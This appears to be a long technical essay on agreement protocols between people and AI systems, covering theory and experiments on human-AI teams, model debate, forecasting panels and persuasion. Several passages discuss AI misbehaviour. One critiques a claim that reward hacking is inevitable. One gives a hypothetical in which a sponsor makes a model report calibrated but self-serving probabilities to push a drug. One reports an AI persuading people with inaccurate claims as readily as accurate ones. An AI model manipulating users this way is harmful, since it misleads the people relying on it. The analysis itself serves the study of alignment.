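*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out that signals independent given the outcome always satisfy the rectangle condition for Kullback–Leibler divergence. They can violate it for squared error. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of patients, and each party sees the result of a different test that always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 9 per cent, and two raise it to about 50 per cent. The first test lowers the mean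 squared error by 0.0008 and the second by a further 0.0041, so the tests are complements by this measure. Both parties' initial estimates are always between 0 and 10 per cent. If they treated a gap of less than 10 percentage points as agreement, they would stop before sharing anything, and two positive results would leave both at about 9 per cent when their combined evidence supported about 50 per cent.

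Kong and Schoenebeck's argument is much shorter than that of Frongillo and colleagues, but it is hard to adapt to squared error. It relies on mutual information being symmetric, meaning that A reveals as much about B as B does about A, and the corresponding measures for other kinds of error may not be symmetric.

Their approach also shows when people would want to share what they know. In a prediction market that pays traders by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the expected payment for revealing a signal equals the information it adds. Alice would earn 0.278 bits for announcing her test result before Bob and 0.182 for announcing it after him, so she should speak at once. With the coins, the first to reveal earns nothing and the second earns the full bit, so both have a reason to wait. The agreement theorems assume that the parties are honest, so this problem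 doesn't arise.

### How often evidence fits the condition

Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is strong in one sense, because it has to hold on every rectangle. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* proves that a positive fraction of randomly chosen information structures satisfy it, however many signals each party might hold. The proof constructs one structure that satisfies the condition with some slack, so structures close to it also satisfy the condition. It doesn't estimate the fraction, which could be tiny.

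The exact condition requires that if two different pieces of evidence would lead Alice to the same estimate, Bob can treat them as interchangeable, whatever he knows. Aumann's coin of unknown bias does not meet this requirement, because one head in one toss and three heads in four both lead Alice to say 2/3. If Bob has seen a single tail, the pooled estimate is 1/2 in the first case and 4/7 in the second. People often reach the same opinion from very different amounts of evidence, so exact rectangle substitutes are probably uncommon outside simple models.

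Small violations of the condition matter less. The paper shows that if the condition fails by at most s on average for every division of the signals into rectangles, the bound on the parties' squared distance from the pooled estimate rises from 10ε^(1/3) to 10ε^(1/3) + s. In the example with 1/2 and 4/7, treating Alice's two kinds of evidence as the same adds at most 0.0013 to Bob's squared error. For the coin flips, s is 1/4, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

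The most serious failures are likely when the answer depends on how the parties' facts combine. In the earlier sepsis example, the lab result was worth nothing on its own but 0.04 to someone who knew about the fever. Two noisy readings of the same fact, such as two tests for one disease or two witnesses to one event, are much more likely to be substitutes.

Parties may fail to pool even helpful evidence if they don't know what kind of evidence the others have. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective intelligence in science*, consider a hypothesis and two alternatives, all equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first alternative and another has ruled out the second, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each announces a probability of 1/2 for it. If everyone believes that the experts ruled out different alternatives, both move to 1 in the next round. If everyone wrongly believes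 that they ruled out the same one, they stay at 1/2, and if everyone considers every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle on about 0.69. Osipov and Osipov think this is normal when strangers study a hard scientific question, and they propose a market with a chat in which experts share the evidence itself.

The pooled estimate can also be poor. If Alice and Bob have read the same mistaken report, their signals are perfect substitutes. Their agreement is perfectly accurate in the theorem's sense, but it is no better evidence than one person's opinion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same danger in groups of AI agents, where a majority may reflect separate assessments or one early, confident mistake that the others repeated.

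Both accuracy theorems place their conditions on the common prior, so parties without one can't use them directly. *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, gives an accuracy guarantee that needs no common prior. Each party must keep using its own data in every round, and the evidence must meet a weak learning condition: whenever the pooled evidence allows better predictions than a constant, at least one party can do somewhat better than a constant on its own evidence. The coin flips fail this condition too.

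## Agreement among many agents and on many questions

A difficult medical case may require several specialists and prediction models to agree on several questions at once. If the parties share a prior or are calibrated, adding more parties lengthens the conversation only moderately. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about parties who have no common prior and must agree on many objectives, but some of the proofs don't support it.

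### Passing estimates through a network

Aaronson considers N parties with a common prior, each of whom can send messages only to certain others. The network must contain a route from every party to every other. Parikh and Krasucki had proved that such parties eventually reach exact agreement if they keep using every link, but did not show how long this takes. Let d be the network's diameter, the number of links on the shortest route between the two parties farthest apart. By Theorem 10, every pair reaches (ε, δ)-agreement after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

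The parties follow a fixed schedule. They choose a hub party and two sets of links (*spanning trees*), one leading outward from the hub to everyone and the other leading back. On the outward pass, each party hears from its neighbor nearer the hub before sending its own message, and on the inward pass, it first waits to hear from those further out. The two passes then repeat.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and want to estimate the average of the three. Alice is the hub, and the other two can talk only to her. She sends each of them her estimate, which reveals her bit. Their replies reveal their bits, so Alice knows the average. She sends it to each of them, and all three agree after six messages.

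The proof again uses mean squared estimates, but tracks the lowest one in the group. After a message, the listener's mean square is at least the speaker's, so within 4N messages every party's mean square is at least the highest that any party had at the start. If two parties still disagree, a route of at most 2d links through the hub connects them, so some two neighbours on that route must differ by at least 1/(2d) of the gap between the two parties. By the time one of these neighbours has spoken to the other, some party's mean square is at least δε²/(64d²) above the old minimum. Another 4N messages spread this gain to everyone. The minimum therefore rises by at least that amount every 6N messages, and it can't exceed 1, which gives a limit of 384Nd²/(δε²) messages.

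The limit depends heavily on the shape of the network. If 100 parties all talk to a central hub, d is 2 and Nd² is 400. If they form a ring in which each can talk only to the next, d is 99 and Nd² is about 980,000. Aaronson notes that sending messages in a random order would also work, and that letting many parties speak at once would almost certainly lower the limit.

Theorem 10 applies to each pair of parties separately. A hundred parties form 4,950 pairs, so even if each pair has only a 10 per cent chance of being more than ε apart, at least one pair may almost always be that far apart. To bring all N parties within ε of one another with probability 1 − δ, Aaronson replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the limit by N².

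### One calibrated hub

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* extends its two-party result to n parties who speak in turn about each day's case. Given enough days, they agree within 2n/(ε²δ) rounds on a fraction 1 − δ of the days. For ten parties with ε = δ = 0.1, that is 20,000 rounds, or 2,000 turns each. The number of turns per party doesn't depend on n, so the total grows only because more parties are taking turns.

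Here too, it is enough for one party, the hub, to satisfy conversation calibration with respect to each of the others, and for each of them to satisfy it with respect to the hub. The other pairs don't need to meet the condition.

Suppose the distinguished party is a prediction model, and a surgeon's replies differ from its last estimates by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days. As in the two-party proof, the replies then have a mean squared error more than ε²δ lower than those estimates, if the error from bucketing is negligible. The model's next estimates keep that improvement, so a nurse who responds to them starts from the lower error. The surgeon and the nurse don't have to be calibrated toward each other, because each benefits from the other's improvements through the model's estimates. If both end up close to the model's estimates, they are also close to each other.

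Calibrating the model against all the other parties' forecasts jointly would require checking far more combinations than calibrating it against each party's separately. Suppose there are nine other parties, and each party's estimates, including the model's, are divided into ten ranges. Pairing the model's ranges with those of each other party gives 100 combinations per party, or 900 in all, whereas joint calibration would involve 10^10. Each additional party adds 100 combinations to the pairwise total but multiplies the joint total by ten.

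The 900 groups overlap, since each patient belongs to one group for every other party. Converse's separate forecasters no longer work, because they could give nine different estimates for the same patient. The model instead needs a single forecast that stays unbiased across many overlapping groups, which it can compute with UnbiasedPrediction, the method behind Converse-Action.

### Alignment as agreement on M objectives

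Alignment means getting AI systems to act according to human values. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, models it as a conversation among N parties, some human and some AI. They have M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has D possible states and a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The messages the parties exchange represent the ratings, comparisons and safety flags that people provide when they train AI models.

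Each party has its own prior and its own evidence. The N parties reach *⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement* when, for each of the M objectives and every pair of parties, the pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. The *prior distance* ν between two parties is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between their prior probabilities. If two astronomers give an infinite universe prior probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, they differ by 0.4 on an infinite universe and by 0.4 on a finite one, so ν is 0.8.

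| Result | Applies to | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | every protocol, in some cases | at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Proposition 2 | protocols that leave the parties' beliefs no further apart than their priors | at least order MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Proposition 3 | protocols that first build a common prior, with each bit shifting the odds by a limited factor | at least order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
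| Theorem 1 | all cases | order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages are enough |

Proposition 2 adds little to Proposition 1 because it assumes that ν is at most 1. Proposition 3 adds much more because its parties have to reconcile their odds across all D states, and each bit can change those odds only slightly.

In the first stage of the conversation in Theorem 1, the parties talk until some common prior would explain their current beliefs. Each informative message splits a cell in at least one party's partition, and a partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so there are fewer than ND splits among the N parties. In the worst network, each split may take on the order of N messages, which gives on the order of N²D messages per objective. In the second stage, the parties adopt the common prior and follow Aaronson's spanning-tree schedule. The dependence on D, which Aaronson's bounds avoid,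 comes entirely from the search for a common prior.

Suppose ten parties have five objectives, with ε = δ = 0.1. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about a million. With all hidden constants set to 1, the search for a common prior takes up to 520 million messages, and agreement afterward takes up to 12.5 trillion. The 12.5 trillion is partly due to a misquotation. The paper cites Theorem 10 with (δε)² in the denominator, where Aaronson has δε². Using the correct version changes the bound from M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) to M²N⁵/(δε²), or 2.5 billion messages. But if 100 facts describe a state, the search alone takes up to 6 × 10^32 messages, far more than either bound for the agreement step.

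### Two gaps in the proofs

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves Proposition 1 by summing the minimum communication required for two parties over all pairs and all objectives. Every message in the model is a broadcast, so this sum counts the same message many times when several parties hear it.

For example, suppose ten parties each hold a random number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average within 0.01. If each announces the first four binary digits of their number, all their estimates come within 0.01 of each other. These 40 bits are enough for all 45 pairs to agree. Even without broadcasts, a hub could collect the numbers and send back the total, so communication would still grow with N rather than N². The argument therefore doesn't establish the factor N². The factor M is better supported, at least for unrelated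 objectives.

A more basic problem with Theorem 1 is that its proof assumes the parties' messages will keep splitting cells as long as they disagree. Aumann's theorem guarantees this for parties with a common prior, but these parties don't have one. Suppose there are two states, and neither Alice nor Bob has any evidence about which is true. Alice's prior gives the first state a probability of 0.7, and Bob's gives it 0.3. Alice would announce 0.7 in either state, and Bob would announce 0.3, so their messages rule out nothing. Their probabilities stay 0.4 apart forever, and no common prior fits both of their beliefs.

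Almost any two different priors would produce the same result. The theorem needs a further condition, for instance that the messages eventually reveal the true state to everyone, after which their priors no longer matter. Without such a condition, Aaronson's conclusion that lasting disagreement comes from different priors still stands.

Calibration avoids the search for a common prior. The paper's comparison table doesn't list *Tractable Agreement Protocols* as handling several objectives, but that work's theorem for lists of d numbers does handle them. The theorem's limit is on the order of nd/(ε²δ) rounds, or 50,000 for ten parties and a list of five numbers, regardless of the number of states. But those parties learn the true outcome after each case, and it isn't clear what would count as the true outcome for an objective such as harmlessness.

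### Rare states

Nayebi also studies parties with limited computing power, who can evaluate f and draw samples from each other's priors, much as in Aaronson's sampling tree. He counts the time for people and AI systems separately, because asking a person usually takes longer. The upper bound on the total time grows exponentially with N²D.

In the paper's example, two parties share a prior and want very loose agreement on one objective, with ε = δ = 1/2. The bound is about 10^(10^13.28) calls to the subroutines, a number with 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's analysis of the same case, with the corrections described earlier, gives a number with about 32,000 digits. The first number is larger because the general formula allows for 18,432 messages, while Aaronson's smoothed protocol needs at most 16, and the number of calls is exponential in the cube of the number of messages. Both figures are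 upper limits for one procedure, so neither shows that agreement is hard.

Proposition 5 gives a lower bound for procedures of this kind. It uses two priors that differ by a small amount ν because of one very rare state. The parties can't detect the difference by random sampling until they draw that state, which takes on the order of 1/ν samples. If ν is about e^(−D), the number of samples is exponential in D. The paper concludes that sampling systematically under-covers rare, high-loss states, and that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

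The claim about coverage is sound. If a catastrophic state has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million tests.

The large number of samples in the proposition, however, is needed only to find an exact common prior, not to reach agreement. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a tiny difference between the priors has almost no effect on the expected scores, so the two parties meet the paper's definition of agreement before they exchange any messages.

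This feature of the definition is worrying for safety, because a person and an AI system could count as agreeing about harmlessness while holding opposite views of the one state that leads to catastrophe.

Concluding that poor coverage makes reward hacking inevitable also requires an assumption about behaviour, because nothing in the model takes actions or searches for high-scoring states. A system could exploit its reward in a state that the tests missed, but whether it does depends on how it was trained and what it can find.

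### How much of alignment the model covers

All the parties use the same function f, so they agree on how good each state would be and disagree only about which state they are in. The model can represent an AI system that is unsure what people want, if the description of a state includes those wants, but not a system that knows what people want and prefers something else. It also assumes that everyone reports honestly, and it doesn't require anyone to act on the agreed estimate.

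These omissions are deliberate. In a June 2026 talk at a conference on fifty years of Aumann's theorem, Nayebi explained the principle that if something is already inefficient for rational, cooperative parties with unlimited computing power, we should avoid it in practice, because dishonesty or limited intelligence could only make matters worse.

This is a fair argument for taking a lower bound seriously, but it applies only to the cases the bound covers. Proposition 1 shows that agreement requires a lot of communication for some objectives and priors, and the ones people care about may be easier. Human values also overlap a good deal. Someone who knows what a person thinks of theft can make a reasonable guess about fraud, so reaching agreement on fraud after theft takes less communication.

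The general lower bound is also small for realistic numbers. With the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 1,700 bits for ten parties and five objectives at ε = 0.1, or roughly 210 characters of plain text. For a million objectives, it is about 40 megabytes. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every possible state has its own objective. The paper suggests that its bounds could inform thresholds for regulating AI, but in the five-objective example the lower bound is about 1,700 bits and the printed upper bound is more than 12 trillion messages.

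On the use of averages, Nayebi replies that agents don't always need to agree fully on expected scores. The function f can instead record whether a particular action is best, and the framework can also represent rare events. Nayebi leaves open whether agreeing on a measure of risk would take less communication than agreeing on an average.

The practical advice is to keep M, N and D small. A coding assistant needs only the few objectives that matter for writing software. For more general systems, Nayebi recommends starting with *corrigibility*, meaning that a system accepts correction and doesn't resist shutdown, because people can agree on this without settling their other moral differences. To deal with rare states, developers should concentrate their tests on situations where failure would be most serious.

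Arithmetic supports the advice about testing. Suppose the one-in-a-million catastrophe can occur only in a recognisable kind of situation, which makes up one case in a thousand. Its probability within that group is one in a thousand, so 5,000 tests from the group have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing the catastrophe at least once. But testers have to know in advance which situations belong to the group.

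## What is known about human–AI and AI–AI use

The practical case for agreement protocols is that a doctor and a prediction model can reach estimates that are, on average, at least as accurate as either party's first ones, without having to share or interpret each other's evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* presents this as an alternative to requiring the doctor to either follow the model or ignore it. The tutorial by Collina and colleagues calls this accuracy guarantee "do no harm".

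The protocols' guarantees require each party to report honestly and to give replies that are calibrated given what the other has just said. Both parties must also learn the outcomes and see enough similar cases to become calibrated, which in the worst case means trillions. Most of the relevant experiments let people or language models exchange answers more loosely than the protocols require, so they are better evidence about these conditions than about the theorems.

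### Teams of people and AI

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools experiments on people working with AI and updates automatically. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons that also included AI working alone, the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) below whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random team score would beat a random score from the better party about 40 per cent of the time.

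Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already found that human–AI teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, across more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), these teams beat both parties by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the teams did worse in decision tasks and better in content creation, and that the experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect.

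Results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one team. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much stock to order in three scenarios. A standard optimisation algorithm advised people working without a language model, the language model working without people, and teams of both. The teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 for the better of the two alone (p = 0.0001).

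The agreement theorems don't predict an average shortfall for parties who are conversation calibrated. The experiments don't refute the theorems, since they measure performance in many different ways and their participants weren't following a protocol. But they suggest that seeing a model's output isn't usually enough to make people conversation calibrated.

If people simply averaged their estimates with the AI's, they would produce this pattern, in which the team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a model gives half the patients a risk of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and both numbers are calibrated. A doctor who would have said 0.5 for everyone moves halfway toward the model, ending at 0.35 and 0.65. The doctor's mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.1825, which is still higher than the model's 0.16.

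The mistake would be visible in the records, because 80 per cent of the patients given a risk estimate of 0.65 develop sepsis. Converse, the algorithm that lets a model reply, would learn to answer an estimate of 0.65 with 0.8. This repairs the loss if the model speaks last, but a doctor who makes the final decision may keep averaging the two estimates.

Seeing a model's predictions can also change people's calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that a miscalibrated AI system improved it. In the experiment, 300 people judged how likely it was that an image showed a blast cell, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. At first they learned the right answer after each judgment. They then saw an AI system's predictions, in three groups of 100. One group saw plain classifications, another saw the system's original probabilities, and the third saw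 those probabilities after recalibration. In a final phase, they made judgments for a bonus without feedback. The result suggests that recalibrating a model may not be the best way to improve people's calibration. Participants didn't converse with the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's replies would be calibrated in a conversation.

Feedback on outcomes can also mislead. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that human–AI teams can outperform both of their members only if the people learn. In a hospital, however, acting on an agreed estimate can change the outcome used to check it. If early treatment prevents sepsis, the estimate will look too high, and both parties will learn to give lower ones.

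A brief search found no experiment in which people used one of the agreement protocols. The closest work it found was *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), which builds on the same theory. Users set rules for the collaboration, and an algorithm enforces them over a series of conversations by adjusting which answers the AI presents as plausible. This guarantees that the rules hold, but not that the parties agree.

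### Language models that debate

Language models are easier to study, because researchers can run thousands of conversations and check every answer. In a common design, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, answer again, and then take a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit comes from the conversation and how much from the vote. It used five agents and seven benchmarks, covering subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent sees every other agent's answer.

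| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debating | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then a vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate was the most accurate method for both models, and accuracy was lower after longer debates. After five rounds of debate, the vote of the five Qwen agents was slightly less accurate than a single agent.

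Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling an agent's belief during a debate as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn has three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. In each round, the agent adds a matching ball for every answer it hears. If it hears five answers from agents with the same belief, three will be correct on average, which makes six balls out of ten, or 60 per cent again. A particular debate may move the belief toward the correct answer or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same. The belief is therefore a martingale, as long as the average belief of the agents it hears equals its own.

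Estimates in Aaronson's proof are also martingales, yet they become more accurate. His average covers all the states the parties consider possible, including those in which the event doesn't happen, whereas Choi and colleagues follow the belief in whichever answer is correct. For a Bayesian who receives new evidence, that belief rises on average. In the earlier example of two medical tests that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the average probability given to the truth is 0.50 before any test, 0.68 after one and 0.76 after both.

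If debate doesn't raise that belief, the agents are learning nothing from each other. We would expect this from the agreement theorems, because copies of one model that read the same question have no private evidence. If they were Bayesians, they would agree before speaking. These agents differ only because language models choose their words partly at random, and a vote is enough to average out that randomness.

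The martingale result assumes that agents count each other's answers without judging the reasoning behind them. An agent that could recognise a good argument would gain from debate, and there is a hint of this in the experiments. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate reached 84.2 per cent accuracy on medical questions, compared with 82.4 per cent for a vote alone. They also let agents keep any answer that matched the majority, which raised the Qwen agents' accuracy to about 76 per cent, just below that of the plain vote. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, which may be better at judging arguments.

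### Giving each agent different evidence

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents forecast better when each reads different evidence instead of the same evidence. The test used a system called InfoDelphi on 481 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 250 came from the prediction market Polymarket and form a benchmark called PolyGym, and 231 came from a benchmark called FutureX. Each PolyGym question came with up to 20 documents collected before the answer was known.

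All three agents in InfoDelphi are copies of GPT-5.4-mini. They share the most relevant half of the documents, and the system distributes the rest so that each agent has some that the others don't. They make forecasts, exchange arguments and any documents cited in them, and forecast again. They never see each other's probabilities. The system averages their final forecasts and then corrects for the model's tendency to give "yes" too high a probability.

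The table gives the mean squared error of several versions, where lower is better. A dash marks a version without a FutureX result.

| Version | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every question, equal to the share that resolved "yes" | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |
| Shared documents; agents exchange arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Shared documents; arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
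| Divided documents; no exchange | 0.1698 | – |
| Divided documents; probabilities only | 0.1687 | – |
| Divided documents; arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| The same, after the final correction | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |

Debate over shared documents did worse than giving every question the same forecast, although choosing that forecast requires knowing the share of "yes" answers in advance. Dividing the documents among the agents made the panel significantly more accurate on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to private evidence, and the FutureX results support this explanation. On PolyGym, however, agents with shared documents did almost as well as those with divided documents when they couldn't see each other's probabilities (0.1649 against 0.1647). There, the harm seems to have come from agents anchoring on each other's probabilities, at least when they had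 all read the same documents.

Li and colleagues also give a simple model of why private evidence helps. If half of the evidence is public, and public and private evidence contribute equally variable errors, the correlation between two agents' errors is 1/2. Averaging three such forecasts reduces the error variance to two-thirds of a single agent's, whereas averaging three forecasts with identical errors does not reduce it. The calculation assumes that the agents' private errors are independent, but copies of one model probably share some mistakes whatever they read, so the real reduction should be smaller.

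A Bayesian who had read every document would do at least as well as any panel that divides them up, because dividing documents adds no information. Yet the panel beat every single-agent method that Li and colleagues tried, the best of which scored 0.1937 on PolyGym. This suggests a weakness in how the language model reads. A misleading document can distort its reading of all the others, while a panel gets several separate readings. The result therefore provides little evidence about a doctor and a model whose evidence can't be combined in one place.

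The conversation itself added little. On PolyGym, agents with divided documents scored 0.1698 with no exchange, 0.1687 after exchanging probabilities and 0.1647 after exchanging arguments, and these differences could easily be chance. Calibrated parties would have gained more whenever they disagreed, but the final correction shows that these agents weren't calibrated. Li and colleagues chose the correction's settings using PolyGym and applied them unchanged to FutureX, where the correction lowered the error by 0.021. Switching from ordinary debate to divided documents had lowered that error by 0.022.

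Agents who shared all the documents agreed more closely but made worse forecasts than agents who had the documents divided among them. When the documents were shared, the agents' disagreement fell by about three-quarters after a single round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

### A calibrated model that works for someone else

Calibration doesn't ensure that one party shares the other's interests. Suppose a third of patients would benefit from a drug, and a doctor prescribes it when the chance of benefit is at least 50 per cent. Without further evidence, she prescribes it to nobody. A model can predict exactly who would benefit, but its maker wants to sell the drug, so it has the model report a probability of 50 per cent for everyone who would benefit and for an equal number who wouldn't, and 0 for the rest. These probabilities are calibrated, but they lead the doctor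 to prescribe the drug to two thirds of patients, half of whom won't benefit.

The model's estimates are perfectly calibrated, and the doctor has no other evidence, so she agrees at once. The squared error falls from 0.222 to 0.167, so by this measure the collaboration has done no harm. But the doctor now prescribes the drug to two-thirds of her patients. Her 50 per cent threshold implies that the drug harms a patient who doesn't need it as much as it helps one who does, so on average her patients are no better off than if she hadn't consulted the model.

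Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether competition can prevent it when no available AI system fully shares the user's aims. They extend the theory to conversations between a user, Alice, and k AI systems. The systems know things that Alice doesn't, and each has its own utility function Uᵢ(a, y), where a is her action and y is the true state. Alice's utility function is u. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' utilities comes close to hers:

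| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every a and y,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. Alice doesn't need to know the weights.

In one of the paper's examples, drug companies sponsor medical AI systems. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own sponsored system that adds 0.3 to that drug's utility. Averaging the systems' utilities adds 0.1 to each drug, which makes no difference to the choice between them, so ε is 0. The biases cancel this way only if every option has a sponsor. If Alice could also prescribe nothing, the systems would share a bias towards prescribing a drug, which averaging wouldn't remove. The average would favour drugs over no drug by 0.1, and the smallest possible ε would be 0.05.

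Each system's developer commits to a rule for conducting conversations, knowing that Alice will make the best use of the systems available to her. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no developer can do better by changing its rule alone. By Theorem 1, if a perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to the best action that the combined evidence supports, her expected utility in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get from that system.

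In the proof, one developer switches to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use. Alice then learns her best action, whichever developer switches. In equilibrium, no developer gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise. Apart from the constant, this average is within ε of Alice's utility, so the switch can raise her utility by at most 2ε, which means she was already doing nearly as well without it.

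Theorem 6 gives the same guarantee without assuming that an aligned system could lead Alice to the best action. Alice compares the systems in advance and then uses only the best one. The benchmark is still one perfectly aligned system, however much or little that system could tell her.

Theorem 5 draws directly on the agreement literature. Alice reports her true expectations each round and usually chooses the action that looks best. If her evidence and the systems' evidence are informational substitutes, she does almost as well as if she had all of it. The guarantee is extremely weak in practice, since with three actions it takes more than 10^29 rounds to reduce the loss from everything except misalignment to 0.1. The proof also assumes that the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues bounds the error in every case, but that theorem bounds only the average squared error. A version that allows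 for rare large errors should still hold, with different numbers.

### How far competition has been tested

To test the main assumption, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's. They reworded its instructions in 100 ways to simulate 100 imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination had an error about 52 per cent lower than the best single system's. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating given by real viewers, the reduction was 71 per cent. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single system.

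They also compared nine language models with people who had answered public opinion surveys. Combinations of the models again matched individual people better than any single model did. These results are encouraging for the assumption, but they concern average squared error, whereas the assumption limits the error for every action and state. A combination could match a person's views on most questions and still be far off on an important one.

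The study also simulated small markets with up to six systems and computed the equilibrium outcomes. Alice always did at least as well as the theory guarantees and often better, and adding a second system usually helped her considerably. The simulations used one message and gave Alice no evidence of her own, so they didn't test a conversation.

The assumption is easier to satisfy with more systems, but it may take a great many. If each system's utilities equal Alice's plus independent random errors, and there are ten actions and ten states, the paper's formula requires 415 systems to get within 0.1 of hers with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the guarantee would allow her to lose 0.2. Real systems learn from similar data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

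The paper describes its analysis as highly stylised. Developers may never reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. The theory also assumes that Alice draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and that all users have the same utility function.

### Agreement won by persuasion

People can also come to agree with an AI system because it argues well, whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people they tried to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI.

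The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and the best could win up to £1,000. After 43 of them practised against the AI and studied its replies, it still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

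The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

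This kind of agreement is not guaranteed to be accurate. The AI was assigned a position to defend rather than asked for its own estimate, and nobody checked participants' new opinions against an outcome. An agreement protocol offers some protection because it limits messages to numbers or proposed actions and requires each reply to match what happened in past cases. But policy positions rarely have an outcome that could settle who was right, and without one, the protocol cannot detect when one party has merely persuaded the other.

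In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.
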